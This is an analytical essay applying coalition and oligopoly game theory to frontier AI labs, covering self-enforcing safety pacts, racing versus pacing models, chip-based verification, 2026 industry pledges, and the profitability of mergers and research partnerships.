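Suppose there are eight identical labs. Each lab that holds back loses 10 but gives every lab, including itself, a benefit of 3. A lab acting alone would have a net loss of 7 from holding back. Members of a pact decide together, and they hold back only if doing so makes them better off.

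| Labs holding back | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 42 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 56 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 98 |
| 8 | 14 | – | 112 |

The stable pact has four members. If one leaves, the other three would lose 1 each by continuing, so they stop, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. An outsider that joined would get 5 instead of 12. Larger pacts lose members because enough labs remain to carry on without the one that leaves. For example, a lab that leaves the full pact gets 21 instead of 14. Under the stable pact, the eight labs together get only half of the 112 they would get if all of them joined.

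The stable pact is the smallest one that benefits its members, so it shrinks as restraint becomes more valuable. If each lab's restraint gave every lab 6 instead of 3, two members would be enough, and the total gain would be 76 out of a possible 304. If it gave every lab only 1.3, all eight would join, but their total gain would be only 3.2. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that the pact achieves little.

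The test also doesn't show which four labs would join, since each prefers to be an outsider, and it assumes that members keep their promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, point out that "self-enforcing" in this literature means that an agreement is stable, not that it is enforced once in place, so a lab might be happy to remain a member and still cheat.

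### When holding back becomes steadily more expensive

Labs can also choose how much to hold back. A chapter published by the UN's food agency, FAO, works through a version of Barrett's model in which each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Applied to labs, each one nets

wQ − cq²/2,

where q is its own effort, Q is everyone's total effort, and w and c set the benefit and the cost. A lab on its own chooses q = w/c. Each of k members of a pact chooses k times as much, because it counts the benefit to all k of them. The table shows the results for ten labs with w = 10 and c = 0.25.

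| Members | Effort per member | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Three labs join the pact. If one left, the other two would cut their effort from 120 to 80, and the lab that left would still get 4,600. A fourth lab would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The pact achieves about 12 per cent of the gain available from full cooperation.

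With other cost and benefit functions, the number of members ranges from none to all. The more robust finding is that such a pact achieves little when there are many players, because each departure hurts the remaining members only slightly, so they have no reason to react strongly. This is less discouraging for frontier developers because there are few of them. With five labs instead of ten, three still join, but they achieve 45 per cent of the possible gain, and with two labs, both join.

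### Why another theory predicts full cooperation

Chander and Tulkens studied countries that pollute one another and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that all the countries can form an agreement that no country or group would want to leave. The main difference is what a country or group expects to happen if it leaves. Barrett's test assumes that the remaining members keep cooperating, while Chander and Tulkens use the gamma assumption, which is that the remaining members split up and act alone.

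With ten labs, each member of the full pact gets 20,000. A lab that leaves gets 32,600 if the other nine keep the pact and 3,800 if they abandon it. Even nine labs that left together would get only 16,600 each, so under the gamma assumption no group gains by leaving.

Each of the nine remaining labs would lose 12,800 by giving up, which is why Barrett does not find the threat credible. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that tolerating a departure is rational only if the leaver matters little. If it matters a lot, they argue, the others do better to threaten a breakup, which would persuade it to stay. But carrying out the threat helps the nine only if the full pact soon re-forms, so Barrett's assumption seems safer when the remaining labs can still gain from cooperating.

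### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

A pact to slow down also depends on how quickly each side can respond to the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting level plus its progress since then. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

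A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress thus raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

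Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If both pace by developing at speed g, each unit of initial profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) in total. If both race under a constant hazard λ, it is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing together is better when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down.

A second cutoff applies to a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces alone, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than it would give up under joint pacing because its rival does not slow down. It keeps racing unless the hazard λ exceeds (1 − g)α. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

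The last column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent joint pacing from a tie at the threshold is impossible | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium | Above 1 |

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. When strategies can depend on the race's whole history, the firms must still race at low risk if they discount the future heavily enough.

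In the middle range, the firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to end. At an effective hazard of 0.9, tied firms get 0.4 per unit of initial profit by pacing, 16 per cent more than the 0.3448 they get by racing. Fudenberg and Koh then consider a leader at the threshold whose rival always races. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately.

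In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Tied firms that are slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much growth during a long pause while the danger continued. Two firms that could have agreed to pace when they were near the threshold may therefore be unable to do so later.

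Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. But the most profitable agreement is not always the safest. Firms can earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than they do in the pacing equilibrium under some conditions, including a constant hazard and enough growth from a firm's own progress.

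### How quickly a rival finds out

The firms can sustain pacing by agreeing that if either one speeds up, both will race forever. This threat is credible in the middle range because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too, whereas a threat to dissolve a pact that still benefits its members is not credible. The threat to race deters less if the rival learns of the breach late.

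Fudenberg and Koh therefore let each firm keep a new model hidden for a lag L before deploying it, with profits and risks starting only at deployment. A firm that starts racing secretly builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. When the effective hazard is at least the lower cutoff and the hazard always stays below the upper one, pacing is sustainable only if L is at most L*, the lag at which racing in secret is worth exactly as much as pacing. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, while at or above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag.

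With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, L* is about 0.61, measured in units of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, L* falls to about 0.09. Firms that perceive less danger therefore need to see each other's internal progress much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten or eliminate the lag.

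The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### What a third firm would change

The model has only two firms, so a pact either includes both or does not exist, and the model cannot represent a partial coalition like the four labs out of eight. Extending the model to more firms would matter because the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. If two firms paced while an equally advanced third firm raced, the frontier would move as fast as if all three raced.

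In the eight-lab example, each lab's restraint helps a little, whatever the others do. Suppose instead that restraint is worth 24 to each lab if all eight hold back, and nothing otherwise. Each lab then nets 14 in the full pact. If one leaves, the others have no reason to continue, so the leaver gets 0. The full pact is therefore internally stable, and the gamma assumption describes what the remaining labs would do.

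A single lab that doubts the danger can prevent any pact. A lab well below the threshold is less of a problem, because the leaders can limit their pace without it until it catches up. How long that takes depends partly on how quickly it can copy their models.

### Clauses, penalties and payments

A minimum participation clause is meant to make every lab's signature necessary. If the eight labs' original pact takes effect only when all eight have signed, a lab that refuses gets 0 and a lab that signs gets 14. With a minimum of six, the six members would get 8 each and the two outsiders 18 each, so the labs would compete to stay out.

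A clause that requires every lab to take part also gives each lab a veto, which it can use to demand concessions. When this or any other clause dissolves a pact, the remaining labs can sign a new one, and seven labs would still get 11 each without the eighth.

Penalties on outsiders affect the decision to join more directly. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that trade sanctions can turn joining a treaty into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, banned trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members.

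If each member of the four-lab pact imposes a loss of 2 on every outsider, perhaps by refusing to supply it with computing services, an outsider gets 12 − 8 = 4 but would get 5 by joining. It joins, and the remaining outsiders then have an even stronger reason to follow. Once every lab is in the pact, a lab that left would get 21 − 14 = 7, compared with 14 for staying. But if each member imposes a loss of only 1, an outsider facing four members still gets 8 and stays out. Doubling a penalty that has no effect may therefore be enough to bring every lab in. Members must also be willing to accept their own losses from imposing the penalty, and excluded labs could object that the pact protects incumbents.

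Side payments would not make a five-member pact stable. When a fifth lab joins, the four existing members gain 3 each, or 12 in total, so they could pay it the 7 it needs to match its outside payoff of 12. But each of the four would then net 3.25 and could get 12 by leaving. Barrett concludes that compensating payments alone have virtually no effect on what a self-enforcing agreement can achieve. He argues that under the Montreal Protocol, they mainly shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut emissions to getting them to pay poorer countries to cut theirs.

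Payments work much better if the payers can commit to staying in the pact. If four labs commit, they can pay 7 to each of the other four. The labs that receive payments then get 21 each, as much as they would get by leaving the full pact, and the committed labs get 7 each instead of 2.

Chander and Tulkens propose payments among parties that differ in their costs and in the harm they face. Each party receives the cost of its own restraint and pays a share of the total cost in proportion to the harm it suffers from the common danger. Suppose that restraint costs three labs 10, 4 and 1, and that they bear a fifth, two fifths and two fifths of the harm. On balance, the first lab receives 7, the second pays 2 and the third pays 5. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge that a party can reduce its contribution by understating how much the danger affects it.

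### Verification through chips

Payments and penalties affect who joins a pact but do not reveal secret cheating. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study AI chips with an added processor that can prove how the chip has been used or enforce limits on its use. They analyse an agreement between two rival states or blocs, but the same analysis applies to two developers.

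Staying in the agreement is worth 1, and both losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. If winning is worth U, an uncontrolled race leads to catastrophe with probability d, and the first side to cheat wins with probability p, the agreement holds when

U(1 − d)p < 1.

If the value of winning, U, is 1.5 and d is 0.1, p must be below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie expect fast detection to keep p close to 0.5, since the other side could respond quickly. But the result is sensitive to U. If U is 2, p must be below 0.56.

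Chips that only report violations let each side redirect its computing power to unrestricted development if the agreement fails, so the agreement could collapse very quickly. Chips that block violations prevent this as long as they work, but a side that finds a way around them gains a larger advantage because its rival's chips remain restricted.

The formula also shows why a leader may refuse to join. A side with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so the other side would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08 to get it to join. Aarne and Petrie note that treating defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe is unrealistic and may make cheating look less attractive than it is.

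### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a different kind of incentive. A voluntary regulator would help pairs of labs share compute, data and research results that do not conflict with their competitive interests. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend most of the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

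Suppose a deal is worth 10 to two labs together. Arranging it themselves would cost 12, but the matchmaker charges only 4, so each lab gains 3 by using it. Once the labs have met, they might be able to arrange their next deal cheaply and save 2 each in fees. Kapelko's answer is to exclude labs that bypass the matchmaker. If each lab expects one deal per period and values each period's gains at half those of the period before, an excluded lab would lose 3 in future gains, which is more than the 2 it would save, so it keeps paying. If it values them at only a third, it would lose 1.5, so it bypasses the matchmaker.

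The deals also speed up AI development, so Kapelko sets the matchmaker's fee equal to the expected harm from that acceleration. But labs won't pay more than the deal is worth to them, or more than it would cost to arrange it themselves. That cost may be low, because frontier labs are few and know one another. If the expected harm exceeds either limit, the matchmaker must charge less than the harm or lose the deal.

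Kapelko also shows that the mechanism fails if the research it funds advances capabilities too much, and that arranging more deals does not help in that case. Even when the mechanism works, no lab promises to slow down. The matchmaker pools capabilities to fund safety research, so its benefits depend on that research outpacing the capabilities progress that the matchmaker accelerates.

### The pacts of 2026

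The agreements and proposals of 2026 mostly lack these incentives. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. The old pledge was in effect a pact with one member, and in the eight-lab example a lone member loses 7. A lead makes pausing less damaging to a developer, but in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range even a leader loses by slowing down if its rival always races.

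In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to control how fast frontier AI advances. The letter does not bind any company, so it is better understood as a request for the means to make a pact than as a pact itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists Amodei's three steps: evaluators embedded in companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to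 the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay in detection that makes secret racing attractive, if each company learns enough from the other's evaluators to notice a change of pace. The evaluators would not limit the pace themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

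Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit notes that the accord has no legal force.

| Arrangement | Who has made a commitment | Who is outside | Likely cost of leaving |
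|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause policy | Anthropic | Every other developer | Damage to its reputation |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Individual employees | All developers, as companies | Almost none |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Meta and the Chinese developers, among others | Damage to reputation; the other company might also withdraw |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Chinese developers and American companies that did not sign | Damage to reputation and to relations with the White House |

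The accord has the most members, including the otherwise sceptical Meta, but it calls for auditing and oversight rather than a slower pace. Its wide membership is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would stay in a pact that required them to give up a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI's matching pledges come closer to a self-enforcing agreement, since each company can respond if the other withdraws. But neither could use that threat to restrain Meta or a Chinese developer that approached the frontier without making the same commitment.

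## Why mergers and partnerships may not pay their members

A merger would solve the enforcement problem that weakens voluntary pacts, because a single owner can order two labs to share their data and compute. But the merged company may earn less than its parts did separately, even if the merger costs nothing to arrange. Economists call this the merger paradox. It arises in the Cournot model, where firms sell identical products, each chooses how much to sell, and total sales determine the price.

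Suppose three identical labs sell access to equivalent models. The highest price any customer would pay for a million tokens is 20 dollars, and serving them costs 8 dollars. The price per million falls by a dollar for each quadrillion tokens that the labs together sell in a year. In equilibrium, each lab sells 3 quadrillion tokens a year at 11 dollars per million and makes a profit of 9 billion dollars.

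Now A and B merge. If C kept selling 3, the merged lab would do best to cut its sales from 6 to 4.5, which would raise the price to 12.50 dollars and the pair's profit from 18 billion to 20.25 billion. But the higher price gives C a reason to sell more, and the merged lab then does best to cut its sales further. The adjustment ends when each side sells 4, at a price of 12 dollars, and earns 16 billion. A and B together then earn 2 billion a year less than they did before the merger, while C earns 7 billion more.

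The merged lab could go back to selling 6, but it would not stay there, because it would again gain by selling less. *Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980) splits the change in profit in the same way, into a gain if firms outside the merger keep their sales constant and a loss when they expand.

In general, each of n identical firms earns a profit proportional to 1/(n + 1)². If m of them merge, n − m + 1 firms remain, and the merger pays only if

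(n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)².

Two out of three firms would lose by merging. With ten firms, a merger of eight would also lose money, so at least nine must merge for it to pay. A merger of less than 80 per cent of the firms never pays, and four out of five firms would only break even. Even 98 per cent may be too few, since 2,450 out of 2,500 firms would lose by merging.

Losses can also grow as more firms join a merger. Salant and colleagues calculate that in an industry of 12 firms, the loss is greatest when seven merge. A pool that recruited one lab at a time would face growing losses before it became profitable.

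### What a cost saving changes

These results are for mergers that do not lower production costs. If pooling instead lowers the merged lab's serving cost by a share d of the 12-dollar gap, the merged lab in the three-lab example earns 16(1 + 2d)² and C earns 16(1 − d)².

The merger is profitable for its members when 16(1 + 2d)² exceeds 18, which requires a saving, d, of about 3 per cent of the gap, or 36 cents per million tokens. C loses from the merger only when 16(1 − d)² falls below 9, which requires a saving of more than 25 per cent, or 3 dollars. Between these thresholds, all the labs gain and their customers pay more than before.

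The price also falls below its original 11 dollars at exactly 25 per cent. C's costs have not changed, so its profit depends only on the price. In this model, C therefore welcomes a merger that raises prices and opposes one that lowers them, and a competition authority should be wary of treating C's complaints as evidence of harm to customers. (A pool that denies its rivals something they need can harm both.)

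If m of n labs merge, outsiders lose when the saving exceeds (m − 1)/(n + 1), a threshold that falls as n rises. When two of ten labs merge, for example, the merger is profitable above a saving of about 3.2 per cent, and outsiders lose above 9.1 per cent.

Savings on training affect a merger differently from savings on serving, because serving costs rise with sales while a lab pays for a training run once, however many tokens it sells. If merging A and B eliminates a duplicate training run, the merger is profitable as long as that run would have cost more than 2 billion dollars a year. The saving does not affect how much the merged lab wants to sell, so C still gains 7 billion dollars. If the labs instead use the money to train a better model, customers will pay more for it, which affects competition in the same way as a lower serving cost.

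### Pooling research while selling separately

A and B lose by merging because they stop competing with each other for customers. They could avoid this loss by sharing the technology that lowers their costs and still selling separately, which would give them a joint profit of 18(1 + 2d)² instead of the 16(1 + 2d)² they would earn by merging. All profits in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

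| Saving per million tokens | Merged pair earns | C earns beside merged pair | Two partners earn together | C earns beside partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| $1 | 21.8 | 13.4 | 24.5 | 6.25 |
| $3 | 36 | 9 | 40.5 | 2.25 |
| $6 | 64 | 4 | 72 | 0 |

Any saving helps the partners and hurts C, because both partners sell more and the price falls. For the same saving, the partners together earn an eighth more than they would as a merged company.

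A merger may, however, save more than a partnership. Davidson and Ferrett (2005), in *Mergers in Multidimensional Competition*, note that partners have a strong incentive to hide some research results from each other, and that contracts to prevent this are likely to be too costly to write and enforce. The oil companies BP and ARCO made a similar argument for their merger, which American regulators approved in 2000, saying that more than twenty years of contracts had failed to secure the benefits of pooling what they knew. In the three-lab example, a partnership must save about $2.49 per million tokens to match a merger that saves $3, so the partners do better to merge if they would otherwise withhold more than about a sixth of the benefit.

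Economists call a partnership of this kind a research joint venture. In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin set out a well-known model of research by two competing firms. Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang extended the analysis to more firms in 1992. They distinguished ventures whose members share results but set their own research budgets from ventures whose members also set budgets jointly, as Davidson and Ferrett explain.

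The difference matters even for two labs with no outsider. Suppose each lab can lower its serving cost by x dollars per million tokens by spending 2x² billion dollars on research. The other figures are the same as before.

| Arrangement | Research spending per lab | Fall in each lab's serving cost | Profit per lab after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 4.5 | $1.50 | 15.75 |
| Shared results, separate budgets | 1.1 | $1.50 | 19.1 |
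| Shared results, joint budget | 5.9 | $3.43 | 20.6 |

When the labs share everything but set separate budgets, each lab's research helps its rival as much as itself, so each spends only a quarter as much as before. They reach the same cost while spending less on research, but customers don't benefit. With a joint budget, the labs count the gain to both and do more research, which lowers the price from 11 dollars to about 9.71.

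Labs that set their research budgets jointly can end up doing less research than they would separately. If less than half of each lab's cost reduction would reach the other, one lab's progress mainly takes customers from its partner, so the partners agree to do less. A venture that coordinates budgets but shares little may therefore slow progress, which could suit labs that want a safety pact but would be worse for their customers.

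These models assume that every firm in the industry takes part, so they do not predict how large a venture will be or what will happen to outsiders. Davidson and Ferrett address part of this gap with a model in which two firms merge and all the firms choose how much research to do. If the merging firms' technologies are close enough for each to use much of the other's research, the two gain, the outsiders lose, and the merged firm becomes larger than its rivals. The merged firm does more research because it can use each result twice, and the outsiders do less because they expect to sell less. With quantity competition and little overlap in technology, the merger paradox returns. With intermediate overlap, all the firms gain, as in the range between 3 and 25 per cent in the three-lab example.

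### When labs compete on price

Frontier developers publish prices for tokens and subscriptions, and their models differ. Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, study markets of this kind, in which firms set prices for similar but not identical products. They find that mergers of any size are profitable and that larger ones are more profitable. When the merged firm raises its prices, outsiders raise theirs too, whereas in the Cournot model outsiders sell more when the merged firm sells less.

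Suppose three labs, A, B and C, would each have 22 million subscribers if they all priced subscriptions at cost. Each lab loses 3 million subscribers for every dollar it charges above cost and gains 1 million for every dollar each rival charges above cost. Working separately, each lab charges 5.50 dollars a month above cost and earns 90.75 million dollars a month. If A and B merge, they each charge 7 dollars above cost and C charges 6. A and B then earn 98 million dollars a month each, and C earns 108 million.

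C still gains more than the labs that merged. But C would do even better by joining them, because if all three merged, they would charge 11 dollars above cost and earn 121 million each. This full merger is stable even under the delta assumption, that the other two labs stay together when one leaves. In the Cournot example, a lab would gain by leaving the full merger under the same assumption, because it would earn 16 billion alone instead of 12 billion as its third of the merger's 36 billion.

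*Mergers and Free Riders in Spatial Markets* reaches a similar conclusion for markets in which different sellers suit different customers. Mergers in these markets are profitable, and staying out of a merger has little advantage over joining it. It has none when firms can charge each customer a different price, as AI developers can when they negotiate with large companies.

Quantity competition fits AI better when chips are scarce. A lab must order chips and build data centres long before it sells any tokens from them, and it may then have to charge whatever price keeps demand within its capacity. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that build capacity first and set prices afterwards can reach the same sales and prices as in the Cournot model. The same merger might therefore lose money during a chip shortage but make money once capacity is plentiful.

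But a shortage also undermines the assumption that every token costs the same to serve. Perry and Porter (1985), in *Oligopoly and the Incentive for Horizontal Merger*, let merging firms combine a scarce asset, which lowers the merged firm's cost of expanding. Suppose each of the three labs has the same stock of chips, and the cost of serving another million tokens starts at 8 dollars and rises by 2 dollars with each quadrillion tokens the lab serves. Before any merger, each lab earns 8 billion dollars. If A and B merge, their cost rises only half as fast, because they can spread the work over twice as many chips. Pooling chips makes the merger only just worthwhile for them, since they earn 16.07 billion dollars together instead of 16 billion, while C's profit rises from 8 billion to 9.52 billion.

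A merged lab can also gain by committing to a large output before its rivals choose theirs, perhaps by building data centres first. Four identical labs with the original costs each earn 5.76 billion. If two merge and commit to selling 6 quadrillion tokens, they earn 12 billion together instead of 11.52 billion, and each outsider's profit falls to 4 billion. The commitment discourages the outsiders from expanding in response to the merger, and that expansion is what makes an ordinary Cournot merger unprofitable.

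### Which mergers would firms choose?

The calculations so far assume that a given set of firms merges. Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, let owners bid for one another's firms, and find that one owner can acquire a whole industry only if it contains relatively few firms. With more firms, each owner demands too much to sell, because it could profit by staying independent while the others sell. In the original three-lab example, suppose A tries to buy both B and C. If B sells and C refuses, C will earn 16 billion a year as A's only competitor, so it will not sell for less. The same is true of B if C sells. A would therefore pay the equivalent of 32 billion a year for a monopoly that earns 36 billion, leaving it with 4 billion, less than the 9 billion it earns now. With only two labs, A would pay 16 billion and keep 20 billion, more than the 16 billion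 it would earn as one of two competitors, so the purchase would succeed.

Kamien and Zang also find that barring any owner from acquiring more than half of the firms would limit or prevent partial monopolies. This cap keeps every merger well below the 80 per cent needed for profit in the simplest case.

*A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999) derives both the groups and the division of profit from bargaining in which a group cannot change once it has formed. It begins with three firms in the same position as the three labs. If each firm foresees how the others would respond to its leaving, the full merger holds together. If A left, B and C would separate too, because they would earn less merged than apart, and A would get 9 billion instead of 12 billion.

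With more labs, one can stay out without stopping the others from merging. If six labs all merged, each would get 6 billion. If one commits to staying out, the other five can earn 3.2 billion each by merging and only 2.94 billion each by working separately, so they merge and the outsider gets 16 billion. A second lab would lose by staying out too. The remaining four would earn only 2.25 billion each by merging, so they would stay separate, and the second lab would get 2.94 billion instead of 3.2 billion.

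Ray and Vohra prove that, with n firms, this process produces one large group and L firms on their own, where L is the smallest whole number for which n − L < (L + 2)² + 1. All the firms merge if there are four or fewer, nine merge if there are ten, and 17 merge if there are 20. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, obtains nearly the same sizes by assuming that members share profits equally. Firms commit to staying out one after another until just enough remain to gain by merging.

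The predictions change if merged groups can merge again. In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions Through Bilateral Agreements in a Cournot Setting* (2006), firms combine two at a time. They all end up in one group if there are enough of them and they are patient enough. Patience matters because the first two-firm mergers lose money and are worthwhile only if larger ones follow. *Endogenous Mergers and Leadership Acquisition in Cournot Oligopolies* (Ferrarese, 2017) assumes that a merged firm chooses its output before its rivals do. A single merger of any size is then profitable, but in equilibrium either two firms merge or all but one do.

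| Theory | How groups form | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Kamien and Zang | Owners bid for one another's firms | One owner of everything only if there are few firms |
| Ray and Vohra; Bloch | Groups form in turn and cannot change | One large group, with outsiders once there are more than about four firms |
| *Sequential Formation of Coalitions Through Bilateral Agreements in a Cournot Setting* | Groups merge two at a time | One group of everyone, given many patient firms |
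| Ferrarese | A single merged firm moves first | A group of two, or of all but one |
| Research joint ventures | Every firm takes part by assumption | No prediction about size |

Ray and Vohra's theory predicts that, with five or six frontier developers, all but one would merge. Competition law would probably prevent this, so the continued independence of the large developers does not refute the theory. The theories are more useful for showing how bargaining rules affect concentration. A lab can profit by staying out if early agreements are irrevocable. But if groups can keep combining, even mergers that lose money at first may lead to a monopoly.

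### SpaceX, Cursor and OpenAI

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, shows another way outsiders can reduce the value of a merger. SpaceX, which had combined with Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, announced in June that it would buy Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, for 60 billion dollars in shares. It completed the deal in August (Shah and Kalia, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the goal was a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX said it had already been training a model with Cursor for several months, so the two companies had begun pooling their work before the deal closed.

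Cursor also depended on the developers it was about to compete with more directly. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor after nearly four years. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the latest its contract allowed, and said it would not provide future models before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. A joint training project that left Cursor independent might not have triggered that clause.

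OpenAI said it withdrew from Cursor because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given its experience with Musk's companies. The decision may also help OpenAI commercially. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that it turns access to models into a competitive tool and strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Either motive could explain the withdrawal, and OpenAI may have had both.

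The Cournot model does not describe this deal well. In the model, the merging firms sell the same product, but Cursor, which SpaceX was buying, was a customer of model developers as well as a competitor to their coding tools. The model also has the outsider, C, selling more after A and B merge, whereas OpenAI, the outsider here, withdrew something the merged company was using.

A merger can also leave its members worse off if it causes a supplier to leave. Suppose Cursor earns 10 a year, its buyer's AI business earns 5, and together they would earn 18 if every supplier stayed. If losing one supplier costs them 4, they earn 14, which is less than the 15 they earned apart. A buyer that valued Cursor on its past earnings would be counting revenue that the purchase could cause it to lose.

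Losing OpenAI as a supplier may do less harm than it suggests. IDC notes that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, although the models will no longer be part of Cursor's managed selection. The jointly trained model could also replace some of what Cursor bought from OpenAI. The 60 billion dollar price reflects what SpaceX expected to gain, so it does not settle whether the merger pays. A better test would be how many of Cursor's customers stay after the shutoff and how much SpaceX saves by supplying them with its own models.

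## Pools that keep others out

A merger may fail because outsiders profit from it, but a pool can last because the players with reason to complain have no better option. Its stability may then show only that one lab has become impossible to replace.

### The indispensable player

In a simple game, every coalition either wins and is worth 1 or loses and is worth 0. The grand coalition wins, and adding members never makes a winning coalition lose. The majority game, where no agreement lasted, and the race in which lab A won everything with its 7 units of compute are both simple games. A simple game has a non-empty core exactly when it has a veto player, which is a player that belongs to every winning coalition.

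If there is no veto player, then for each player some coalition can win without it, so all the other players together can win too. A stable division must give those others at least 1. Since there is only 1 to share, the remaining player gets nothing. This is true of every player, but the shares must add up to 1, so no stable division exists.

If there are veto players, any division of the whole prize among them alone is stable. Every winning coalition includes all of them, so it already receives 1 and cannot gain by leaving. No other player can receive anything in a stable division, because the remaining players could win without that player.

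Suppose lab 1 owns the only cluster large enough to train a certain model, and labs 2 and 3 each own a dataset sufficient to train it. Lab 1 can produce nothing alone, yet the only stable division gives it all of the model's value, because labs 2 and 3 can always undercut each other. If labs 2 and 3 made a binding agreement to sell their data only together, they would jointly have a veto, as lab 1 already does, and any split between them and lab 1 would be stable.

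The result is less extreme when both partners add something. Suppose lab 1 earns 10 with either partner and 12 with both, and nobody earns anything without lab 1. In any core division, lab 3 gets at most 2, since labs 1 and 2 could earn 10 on their own, and the same limit applies to lab 2. Lab 1 therefore gets at least 8 and could get all 12. The Shapley value would give lab 1 only 7.33 and each partner 2.33. Lab 1 and one partner would then have a total of 9.67, so they could gain by dropping the other partner and earning 10.

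The limit on the partners depends on how much a second one adds.

| Worth of all three labs | Most that either partner can get | Least that lab 1 can get |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the partners' contributions do not overlap, and lab 1 is no longer guaranteed any share, even though it still owns all the compute.

### When members stop admitting others

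Members of a pool may also be able to decide who else can join. Under exclusive membership they can refuse applicants, while open membership allows anyone who accepts the terms to enter.

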